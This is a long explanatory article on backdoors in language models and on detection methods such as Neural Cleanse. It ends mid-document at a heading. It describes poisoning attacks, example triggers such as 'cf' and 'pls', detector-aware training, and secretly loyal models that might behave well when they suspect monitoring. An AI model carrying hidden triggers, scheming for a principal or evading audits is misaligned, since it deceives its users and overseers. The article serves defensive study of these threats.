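# How well backdoor detectors for language models work as attacks grow more sophisticated

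## What is a language model backdoor, and what does detecting one mean?

A language model backdoor is a deliberately planted behaviour, called the target behaviour, that appears only under a hidden condition, called the trigger. The model behaves as its users expect on all other inputs, so ordinary testing gives little sign of the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors in image recognition, where the BadNets attack made a classifier misread a stop sign that carried a small visual mark. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) recounts that attacks on text classifiers came next, first with inserted words and later with changes of style or syntax, followed by attacks on models that write free text. Researchers also adapted several detection methods from images to language.

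### A classifier with a hidden word

An attacker might want a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative, to answer "positive" whenever a review contains "cf", a string that almost no genuine review contains. The attacker adds cf to some of the negative reviews in the training data and changes their labels to positive. A model trained on this data learns to judge reviews by their content, but also to answer "positive" whenever cf appears, whatever the rest of the review says. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives nearly the same example, except that its triggers, cf and bb, turn the answer to "negative".

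*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines an attack's poisoning rate as $M/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $M$ is the number the attacker altered. If the attacker adds cf and a false label to 100 of 10,000 training reviews, the poisoning rate is 1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If a tester adds cf to 500 negative reviews and the classifier labels 480 of them positive, the attack success rate is 96%. The test uses negative reviews because a classifier without a backdoor would also label positive reviews "positive". Attackers also want the classifier to be accurate on clean reviews, since poor overall performance would attract attention.

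### The same idea in a chat model

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, gives examples in which the trigger is the word "pls". One model refuses to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but helps when the same question ends in "pls". In a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, "pls" changes the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In another model, the trigger is the person under discussion rather than a particular word. That model explains wind power in neutral terms, but answers a question about Tesla's factories with hostile remarks about the company's owner. A trigger can therefore be a fixed string, a form of wording or a meaning, and some backdoors have no set trigger, so the model itself judges when to act.

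The target behaviour can also be loosely defined. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a chat model that answers the user's question correctly and then moves on to an advertisement for a fictional product. The model wrote new advertisements to suit new questions rather than only repeating those in its training data. Measuring the attack success rate for free text like this requires a judge. Hughes and colleagues could count one-word labels by matching strings, but they needed a second language model to decide whether an answer was harmful or hostile, and that model's errors affect the measured attack success rate.

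### How backdoors get in

In the research literature, attackers most commonly plant backdoors by poisoning the training data. An attacker with access to the finished model can also edit its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Reese and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads an open model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name so that other people use it by mistake. They also report that nobody has yet seen hidden triggers in the wild. Most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and the programme found no coordinated attack on widely used systems when it ran its detectors on models from public repositories.

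Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data (the text, mostly from the web, on which a language model first learns) assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of it. Larger models looked safer under this assumption because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the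 less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so a low poisoning rate does not mean an attack will fail.

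Gibberish is about the simplest target behaviour a backdoor can have. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor from pretraining can survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors can survive in models of up to 4 billion parameters that received only clean post-training. In the largest model, the attack success rate was 92.7% with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. This measure is generous because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the target behaviour. Standard capability tests without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor: after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the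 unpoisoned one 58.3%.

### Three detection tasks

A defender therefore needs methods made for the purpose, and these answer different questions.

| Question | Item judged | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model backdoored? | A finished model | Usually the weights, often some clean samples; for some methods also a clean reference model, or many models already labelled clean or backdoored |
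| Is this training example poisoned? | One example in the training data | The training data, and for many methods a model trained on it whose internal activity the defender can read |
| Is this input triggered? | One input to a running model | Usually the ability to run the model, for some methods its weights, and clean samples for setting the threshold |

Among the best-known methods, Neural Cleanse judges models, activation clustering judges training examples and STRIP judges inputs.

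Defenders differ in what they can access. A developer has the weights and the training data. A company that downloads an open model has only the weights, and a customer who pays for access over the internet may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. Abad and colleagues treat a set of trusted clean samples as a standard assumption at every level of access. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender has only the weights and knowledge of the behaviour to worry about, because an auditor may face a model that has no clean counterpart and whose poisoned data the attacker has deleted. Knowing the behaviour is still a considerable help, since the auditor then knows which tests to run.

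A clean reference model can make detection significantly easier. Reese and colleagues report that this happened when TrojAI's test teams made backdoored models by fine-tuning one known original, because a detector could subtract the original weights and examine the difference. Clean samples are a more modest aid that shows what normal looks like, and so where to set a detector's threshold. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in masked words, describes a detector of triggered inputs that sets its threshold from 50 clean prompts, aiming to wrongly flag 5% of clean prompts. Another 50 clean prompts, run through models without any backdoor, served as a check. Each false alarm among 50 prompts changes the measured rate by two percentage points, so this check can only roughly confirm that the detector meets its aim.

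Success rates from different tasks do not measure the same thing. A 95% detection rate can mean that a detector flags 95 of every 100 backdoored models, or that it flags 95 of every 100 triggered inputs, usually to a model that the experimenter already knew was backdoored. In the second case, an attacker whose input is caught can send another. The harm from false alarms also depends on the task. Wrongly discarding 5% of clean training examples may do little harm, but at the same rate a service that handles a million clean requests a day would wrongly block 50,000 of them daily. Even within one task, the figures generalise poorly. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on image models and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the model and the attack.

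### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

The detection rate is the share of backdoored items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Liu and colleagues call the false positive rate the "false rejection rate" and use "false acceptance rate" for the share of backdoored items that the detector misses, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

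Most detectors produce a score, and their detection and false positive rates depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. For example, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) sorted 22 models from a development set into categories. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". If only "backdoored" counts as a flag, the detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is zero. If "suspicious" counts too, both rates are 100%.

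AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The TrojAI programme first ranked competitors by a measure that heavily penalized confident errors. According to Reese and colleagues, it switched to AUROC because the early detectors were often right but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and teams spent much of their effort adjusting them.

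AUROC can hide how many backdoored models a detector catches at a low false positive rate, which is what a defender most needs to know. One detector might score 90% of backdoored models above every clean model and scatter the other 10% at random among the clean ones. Another might score every backdoored model above 95% of the clean models and below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but with a threshold that allows a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 90% of backdoored models and the second catches none.

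Better statistics will not eliminate some false positives. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained network that keeps misclassifying one category can look much like a backdoored one. Models also learn accidental shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an outsider can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness that nobody planted.

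### Why most flagged models may be clean

Suppose that a repository holds 1,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored, and that a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 backdoored models and 49.5 of the 990 clean ones. That makes 59 flagged models, of which about 16% are backdoored. In general, if $p$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged models that really are backdoored is

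$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

The same detector looks far better on laboratory test sets, where backdoors are common. Roughly half of the 19,264 test models that TrojAI's teams built had backdoors. If 500 of 1,000 models had backdoors, the detector would flag 475 of them and 25 clean models, so 95% of its flags would be right. AUROC would be the same in both settings because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are. Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoors, but 1% may well be too high, since no hidden trigger has been found in the wild. Even at 1%, the false positive rate would have to be below about 1% for more than half of the flagged models to be backdoored.

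False positives are an even greater problem when screening training data. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion tokens, including 250 poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents had the same average length, there were about 155 million of them. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would also flag about 155,000 clean ones.

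### Recovering the trigger and removing the backdoor

Someone left with 59 flagged models could confirm that one is backdoored by finding its trigger, since a candidate trigger is easy to check by inserting it into the model's input and seeing whether the target behaviour appears. Finding the trigger is called trigger recovery, and a detector can do well without it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected when a backdoor switched on with an AUROC above 0.99, but did not identify the trigger. Some of these classifiers had been trained on examples that did not contain the trigger.

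A search for the trigger can also turn up the wrong string. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that adjust an input step by step until the model misbehaves, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, strings that break down a model's refusals in general. A defender who mistook one for the trigger would have learned nothing about the backdoor. Yet recovering part of a trigger sometimes requires little access to the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports doing so from the weights alone, with no data and without running the model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate from the whole vocabulary was a token of the trigger phrase. One token is not the whole phrase, however, and the two models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M, are very small by current standards.

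Removing a backdoor is a separate task from detecting one. A defender can try to remove a backdoor without having found one, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes a method for doing this. Success then means a lower attack success rate with little loss of ordinary ability, which is why Liu and colleagues keep the measures for defence separate from those for detection. A good detector also doesn't show which parts of the model to change to remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They isolated internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of those features had no control over the switch.

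TrojAI scored each removal method by multiplying the fraction of the attack success rate it eliminated by the fraction of the model's ability it preserved, so a perfect repair scored 1. The best score on a leaderboard for large language models, with entries up to December 2024, was 0.52. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

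## What makes one backdoor more sophisticated than another?

Researchers often call one backdoor more sophisticated than another, but the field has no standard scale of sophistication. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) treat an attack's objective as more sophisticated if it is harder to train into a model, and acknowledge that nobody has the tools to measure that difficulty. They want to know whether more sophisticated objectives need more poisoned data, but researchers cannot yet predict the minimum amount needed to plant a particular objective.

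Results so far differ on whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their proportion of the training data. For the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, the number mattered and the amount of clean text hardly did. Draganov and colleagues trained models to favour a person, a country or a religion, and found that the proportion mattered, since 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. A reader of their post suggested that clean text counteracts a broad change of attitude but doesn't weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger string, because it almost never contains that string.

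Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, come closer to a direct comparison. They gave models a secret loyalty, a planted, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation (the principal), in this case a politician. The models learned the loyalty slowly and showed it in about 70% of the conversations that met its condition, while a fixed-trigger backdoor reached nearly 100% with fewer than 1,000 training samples. But the two backdoors differed in both trigger and target behaviour, so it is unclear which difference made the loyalty harder to train.

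### Four levels of trigger

A scale is more useful to defenders if it ranks backdoors by their kind of trigger, because most detectors assume something about the trigger, for example that the same string appears in every triggered input. This scale has four levels, in which the trigger is a fixed string (Level 1), the form of the input (Level 2), its meaning (Level 3) or the model's own judgement (Level 4).

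*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) uses rare words as triggers, a standard example of Level 1. Kurita and colleagues used five two-letter triggers, including "cf" and "bb", to backdoor BERT, an early language model that users download and then fine-tune for their own task. The backdoor survived the fine-tuning. In one complaint about a "lifeless movie", putting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the classifier's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. The attack success rate was at or near 100% in all but one of the sentiment tests, against 4.2% for a clean model given the same inputs. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words because a common trigger such as "the" would set off the behaviour on unrelated text, exposing the backdoor, and would probably be overwritten by fine-tuning.

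A whole sentence is also Level 1 if its wording never changes. Dai and colleagues used inserted sentences in 2019, and Liu and colleagues give "I watched this 3D movie" as an example of a phrase trigger. Several strings that must all appear together are still Level 1. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that spreads its trigger words over different parts of the prompt, which makes accidental activation much rarer. A search for one short string could miss this trigger, even though it consists only of fixed strings.

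At Level 2, the trigger is a sentence pattern or writing style that almost any content can take. Qi and colleagues published one attack of each kind in 2021. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacker rewords the input to fit a set pattern, or rewrites it in a style such as that of the Bible. For example, "The film was dull" might become "Lo, the film was a weariness unto all who beheld it". A different review would get different archaic words, so triggered inputs need not share any one string. ONION, a detector that looks for words that make a text improbable, has much less evidence to use when the whole input reads fluently.

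At Level 3, the trigger is the input's topic. Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack by Yan and colleagues, makes a model respond to requests about a chosen topic as if they also contained a hidden instruction. Chen and colleagues give Joe Biden as an example of such a topic. Draganov and colleagues trained models to speak more warmly of Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. They could not plant the reverse link, from Catholicism to Reagan, and they do not know why. The ToxScreen benchmark of Hughes and colleagues has triggers at Levels 1 to 3. Its Level 2 example is Gen-Z slang.

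A date trigger can belong to Level 1 or Level 3, depending on how the prompt conveys the date. If every triggered prompt contains the words "the year is 2027", the trigger is a fixed string (Level 1), even though it describes a situation. If the model has to work out the date from events that the text mentions, the trigger is the text's meaning (Level 3). Liu and colleagues classify both year markers and future events as sample-dependent triggers, along with syntax and style.

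A level 4 backdoor has no set trigger. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker decides when and how the model misbehaves. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with a model that receives only a goal, such as advancing one person's interests. The model would have to know who that person is and what they want, notice opportunities, weigh the risk of exposure, and choose an action. It might treat two nearly identical requests differently because it suspects that someone is monitoring one of them. It is an open question whether current methods can produce a model that does all this reliably.

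### Breadth of behaviour and detector-aware training

Two backdoors with the same trigger can do very different things, so the breadth of the target behaviour is a separate measure of sophistication. The narrowest backdoors make the model produce one fixed label. Broader ones make it behave in a certain way, such as being hostile towards a company, using new words each time. The broadest make it choose its own actions in pursuit of a goal, so a tester will have trouble writing down in advance what to look for.

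The other separate property is whether a backdoor is detector-aware, meaning that the attacker also shaped the training to weaken the signs that detectors look for. This can happen at any level. For example, training a rare-word backdoor to evade a detector can make it harder to detect, even though its trigger stays just as simple. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* cites an attack called Backdoor Generating Network, which varies its trigger from input to input specifically to evade Neural Cleanse. Cryptographic backdoors go furthest, since their designers aim for a backdoor that no practical test can find.

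The main examples fall into place as follows.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Level | Target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Rare letter pairs | 1 | One fixed label |
| Dai and colleagues | An inserted sentence | 1 | One fixed label |
| Qi and colleagues | Syntax or style | 2 | One fixed label |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | A topic | 3 | Whatever the hidden instruction asks for |
| Lamerton and Roger | Signs that the user holds extreme views that could help the politician | 3 | Encouragement to act on those views |
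| Secret loyalty without a set trigger | The model's own judgement | 4 | Whatever serves the principal |

Lamerton and Roger call their model secretly loyal, but it is at Level 3 because the attacker chose the situation that activates it. "Secret loyalty" describes whom a behaviour serves, not what activates it.

### How others order backdoors

In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank three ways to subvert a model. They consider systematic ideological bias the least concerning because a biased model is always biased, so evaluators can detect it by asking repeatedly about sensitive political subjects. Basic backdoors come next because they can lie dormant during an evaluation. They consider secret loyalties the most severe in the long term because a scheming model is so difficult to detect.

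Ideological bias that is always present has no hidden condition, so strictly speaking it is not a backdoor. The middle category is also very wide. Banerjee and Aarne define basic backdoors by their trigger phrases, but one of their examples, a model that recognises US government code from context and adds subtle vulnerabilities to it, has a Level 3 trigger. Their diagram orders the whole range, starting with attacks that merely make a model worse, from easier to harder to execute. This single ordering has to represent difficulty of execution, severity and difficulty of detection, which need not increase together.

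Lamerton and Roger describe a spectrum from fixed-trigger backdoors through narrow secret loyalties to secret loyalties in general. They call it a spectrum of "payload generality", which suggests the breadth of the target behaviour, but they explain it by the range of circumstances in which the behaviour appears. The two can vary independently. For example, a model might add the same advertising slogan to its answers on hundreds of topics, or respond to one password with an elaborate strategy.

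Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, distinguish activation breadth from action space breadth. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to a model that continuously assesses its context. Action space breadth ranges from one action specified by the attacker to actions the model chooses by its own judgement. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* has since placed ordinary backdoors and narrow loyalties along the same two axes.

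Action breadth is essentially the breadth of the target behaviour. Activation breadth only partly matches the four levels. If a rare word and a rare sentence pattern appear equally often in ordinary text, they are equally narrow, yet a detector that searches for strings could find the word but not the pattern. The levels, however, don't show how often a trigger occurs. "Any question about politics" and "any question about one small village" are both Level 3, but a tester is far more likely to ask a question of the first kind by chance. Neither of Kwon and colleagues' axes covers detector-aware training.

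Papers also define terms differently. Chen and colleagues divide attacks into single-trigger, multi-trigger and "triggerless", but they call an attack triggerless even when it has a trigger, if that trigger is syntax, style or a topic rather than a fixed string. The word would better suit Level 4, where the model itself judges when to act. A defence that works against "triggerless" attacks in their sense may never have been tested on such a model.

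### Does sophistication belong to the attack or to the model?

One objection to ranking attacks by sophistication, raised in the same reader discussion under Draganov and colleagues' post, is that what a backdoored model can do depends on its capabilities as well as on the attacker's method. Even clever poisoning can't make a model scheme for an attacker if the model is incapable of scheming. Banerjee and Aarne accept much the same point about their own ranking, writing that basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties differ mainly in the capability of the model and that the method of attack may be technically identical. For example, poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger model a hidden strategy.

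Treating model capability and attack sophistication as separate axes answers much of this objection at Levels 1 to 3. At these levels the attacker chooses the trigger, although the model still needs some ability to recognise a style or a topic. Suppose that a particular word makes a coding model write vulnerable software. A more capable model may write vulnerabilities that are much harder for a reviewer to spot, which makes the backdoor more dangerous, but it stays at Level 1 because the trigger is the same word.

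Level 4 is different because the model's judgement replaces the trigger. Its definition therefore includes the model's capability, and no choice of axes will separate sophistication from capability at this level. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them in the near future. If they are right, the same attack method could reach Level 4 when applied to a newer model.

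A detection rate should come with the model's name and size as well as the backdoor's level of sophistication. Kurita and colleagues worked with BERT, a small classifier by current standards, while the largest of Lamerton and Roger's models was a 32-billion-parameter chat model. If a detector did well on BERT and badly on the chat model, the trigger would be only one of several possible reasons.

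### A password with open-ended effects

Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes two backdoors that are hard to rank on a single scale. In the first, a password makes the model pursue a hidden goal. In the second, a password removes the model's safeguards, so that it follows any instructions that come next, however harmful. Both triggers are Level 1, like "cf". But the first backdoor's behaviour is as broad as that of a Level 4 backdoor, and in the second, whoever knows the password decides almost entirely what the model does.

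The password loyalty has a Level 1 trigger and open-ended behaviour, and this classification shows where each kind of detector might help. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that there is a trigger to search for, as with any ordinary backdoor, and that once the password appears, the model reasons about its goal as any other secretly loyal model would. Traces of that reasoning may be absent until then, so an auditor who reads the model's internal activity before deployment could find nothing unless they happen to try the right password.

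Forethought expects password loyalties to be "very hard for audits to catch", but it says this in what it labels a rough note and gives no detection rates. The basic reasoning is still sound, because a model tested without the password behaves essentially normally.

### A trigger that does no harm

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer in Spanish whenever a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The string works like a trigger because it is fixed, it reliably changes the model's behaviour, and without it the model answers in the user's language. On the scale, this would be Level 1 with a fairly narrow target behaviour. It also closely resembles backdoors that researchers plant on purpose, since Souly and colleagues and *LLM Forensics* both studied triggers that switched a model's language.

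The developer's feature is not a backdoor, because nobody hides it. The documentation mentions the string, and users type it to get Spanish. If an attacker secretly trained in the same link, the weights could be identical. A detector that examines only the weights or the model's activity cannot tell these cases apart. If it flagged the developer's feature, it would correctly identify a trigger but wrongly treat it as a threat. To avoid this mistake, the auditor would need a list of the triggers that the developer has declared.

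A string that is also a readable instruction adds a further complication, because a capable chat model may obey "Respond Spanish:" without any special training. Rewording the request as "Please answer in Spanish" helps to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary instruction-following, since a model that has only memorised the string may ignore the new wording. If both versions work, the test is inconclusive, because the model may simply be following instructions or the backdoor may have generalised. The levels describe what switches a behaviour on, and harm is judged separately.

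### Why a higher level can be easier to detect

How hard a trigger is to detect depends on whether the defender can inspect triggered inputs or has only the model. Liu and colleagues express the usual view that fixed triggers are overt and easier to detect than syntax or style. That is plausible for someone who inspects triggered inputs, because a well-written paraphrase looks more natural in a film review than "cf" does. But for someone who has only the model, a fixed trigger can easily be harder to find, because ordinary testing will include a broad trigger but almost certainly never a random password. If 1% of an auditor's prompts touch on the trigger topic, the chance that at least one of 300 does so is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, though the auditor still has to notice that the answer is strange.

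The number of candidates a defender has to search also matters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible one-token triggers, which a defender could test one by one. The same vocabulary gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token sequences, which are all still Level 1 but far too many to test. For secret loyalties, a defender can search over possible principals instead of triggers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly state officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes every insider with access to training.

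But each of those checks takes much more work than trying a string, because a test for loyalty has to compare how the model treats one principal with how it treats others across many situations. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the smaller search doesn't straightforwardly make detection easier, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave well throughout. A short list of principals also helps little against a password loyalty, which may not show even when the auditor asks about the right principal.

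The order can change again when the defender screens training data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that a loyalty would need more poisoned examples than a simple backdoor, which would give a filter more chances to catch some. But those extra chances may not be enough. Filtering had little effect on the Reagan backdoor, even when Draganov and colleagues gave the language model used as a filter a full description of the attack and of the entity that the poisoned data favoured. By contrast, a backdoor that teaches a fixed trigger phrase in plain text leaves that phrase in the data for a filter to find. The Level 3 backdoor was therefore harder to stop at this stage, though favouring a religion is very different from pursuing a strategy for a principal.

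A backdoor's level of sophistication predicts which detectors will fail better than it predicts how hard detection will be overall. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for an unusually small change that pushes many inputs towards the same output, on the assumption that a planted trigger provides this kind of shortcut. This assumption fits a fixed string well but a writing style poorly, and a model that itself determines when to act may have no such shortcut.

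## How well does Neural Cleanse's search for a trigger work on text?

Neural Cleanse tests a trained classifier by finding, for each label, the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier give that label. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Suppose a face recogniser labels any photo containing a small white square "Bill Gates". Changing a few pixels is then enough to get that label for any photo, while getting another person's label for every photo takes a much larger change. The defender needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but doesn't have to know the trigger or the target label.

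### Searching for the smallest change

The search treats each label $y_t$ in turn as the possible target. It looks for a pattern $\Delta$, which gives the colours of a candidate trigger, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Applying them to an image $x$ produces

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its original colour, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces that colour completely. The search then solves

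$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is the set of clean images and $f$ is the classifier. The loss $\ell$ is high while the classifier still gives other labels. The size $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, so it roughly counts the pixels that the trigger replaces. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises size, and the search adjusts it along the way so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up with the label $y_t$.

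Without the size penalty, the search could paste a full portrait of Bill Gates over every photo, which would change the label in any face recogniser, backdoored or not. The search also depends on colours and mask values being continuous, because it uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates and makes the slight adjustment to each pixel that would help most.

### Flagging the label that stands out

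The search produces one trigger size per label, and Neural Cleanse then looks for a size that is abnormally small. Suppose that a classifier has ten labels with sizes of 98, 101, 95, 104, 99, 102, 97, 100, 103 and 31. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 68.5, and the median of these distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 2.5. A label of size $s_i$ gets the score

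$$\frac{|s_i - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The last label scores $68.5 / (1.4826 \times 2.5)$, or about 18.5, while no other label scores above 1.3. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its size is below the median and its score is above 2, so it flags only the last one. That label would score only about 3 with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, because its extreme size inflates the standard deviation.

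With only two labels, the rule can never flag anything. If their sizes are $a$ and $b$, the median is halfway between them, so both labels are $|a-b|/2$ away from it. The MAD is therefore also $|a-b|/2$, and each label scores $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, even if one size is 100 and the other is 1. A binary sentiment classifier, which many experiments on text backdoors use, would always pass. With three labels, the rule can flag one, but not reliably. For example, sizes of 90, 100 and 102 give the smallest label a score of about 3.4, although it is only 10% below the median.

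### Results on images

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had a label that scored above 3, and no label in the matching clean models scored above 2. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, however, the rule flagged the backdoored label but also 23 labels without a backdoor. The full search on that model took 5.2 hours.

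Trigger recovery was less consistent. In four of the models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one, with some pixels missing or differently coloured. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a sixth of the planted trigger's size, but still set off the backdoor. The search finds the smallest change that works, which may differ from the one the attacker used.

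Neural Cleanse's outlier rule failed when the trigger on a traffic sign grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, because the trigger's size was no longer unusual. The rule also failed once more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign labels had backdoors, because small sizes had become common. The search still recovered the triggers, so a person inspecting them could have noticed the problem.

Testing so few clean models reveals little about the false positive rate. *SECURITYNET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran Neural Cleanse on public image classifiers presumed to be clean. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, which contains digits from house numbers. One recovered trigger's mask clearly showed the digit 8, and another's showed the outline of a bird. The search had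 reproduced the label's natural features, which would change even a clean model's answer.

The threshold may explain some of these false alarms. If trigger sizes follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels will lie more than two standard deviations below the median. Both datasets have ten labels, so a clean model would have about a 21% chance ($1 - 0.977^{10}$) of at least one false flag. Real sizes may not follow a normal distribution, but testing each label separately creates more chances for a false flag as the number of labels grows.

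### Why text breaks the search

Text is made of discrete tokens, so gradient descent can't move directly from one candidate trigger to a slightly better one, as it can by adjusting the brightness of pixels in an image. A defender also can't try every string once the trigger has several tokens. Trigger size is a much weaker clue than in images, since a one-word trigger is no shorter than any other word.

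A further difficulty is that many ordinary words push a classifier towards a label. If someone adds "magnificent" to a negative film review, a sentiment classifier without any backdoor may well become more positive. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured how badly such words obscure a real trigger. They took Flan-T5-small, a small language model, trained it to classify film reviews, and planted a backdoor that made it answer "positive" after the phrase "Tell me seriously." The attack success rate was 100%. They then ranked candidate strings $z$ by

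$$M_t(z) = \underset{x\,:\,y(x) \neq t}{\text{mean}}\;\Big[\,p\big(y(x) \mid x, z\big) - p\big(t \mid x, z\big)\Big],$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct label of a clean sample $x$, and the mean covers all samples whose correct label is not the suspected target $t$. The formula takes the probability of the correct label, subtracts the probability of the target label, and averages the result. It gives a value near 1 if the string has no effect on a confident classifier and near −1 if the string flips every sample with near certainty.

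The trigger word "seriously" ranked only 830th among single tokens, behind words such as "Effective", "adept" and "infectious", and the whole trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token strings, so the score did not help to find the trigger. It also did not help to tell the backdoored model from a clean one, because the best three-token string scored −0.9990 in the backdoored model and −0.9967 in the clean one.

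A defender could try to exclude naturally positive words with a blacklist, but complete blacklists rarely exist, and one built using the suspect model can exclude the trigger too. The backdoored Flan-T5-small classified the trigger word "seriously" on its own as positive with a probability of at least 0.98, so a blacklist based on that probability would probably contain it.

Chat models pose a different problem because Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label, and a model that writes free text has no list of labels. The methods below are mostly for detecting backdoors in classifiers, including large language models that answer with one of a few fixed words. Scanners such as BAIT instead search for the target response of a model that writes freely.

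### T-Miner, PICCOLO and DBS

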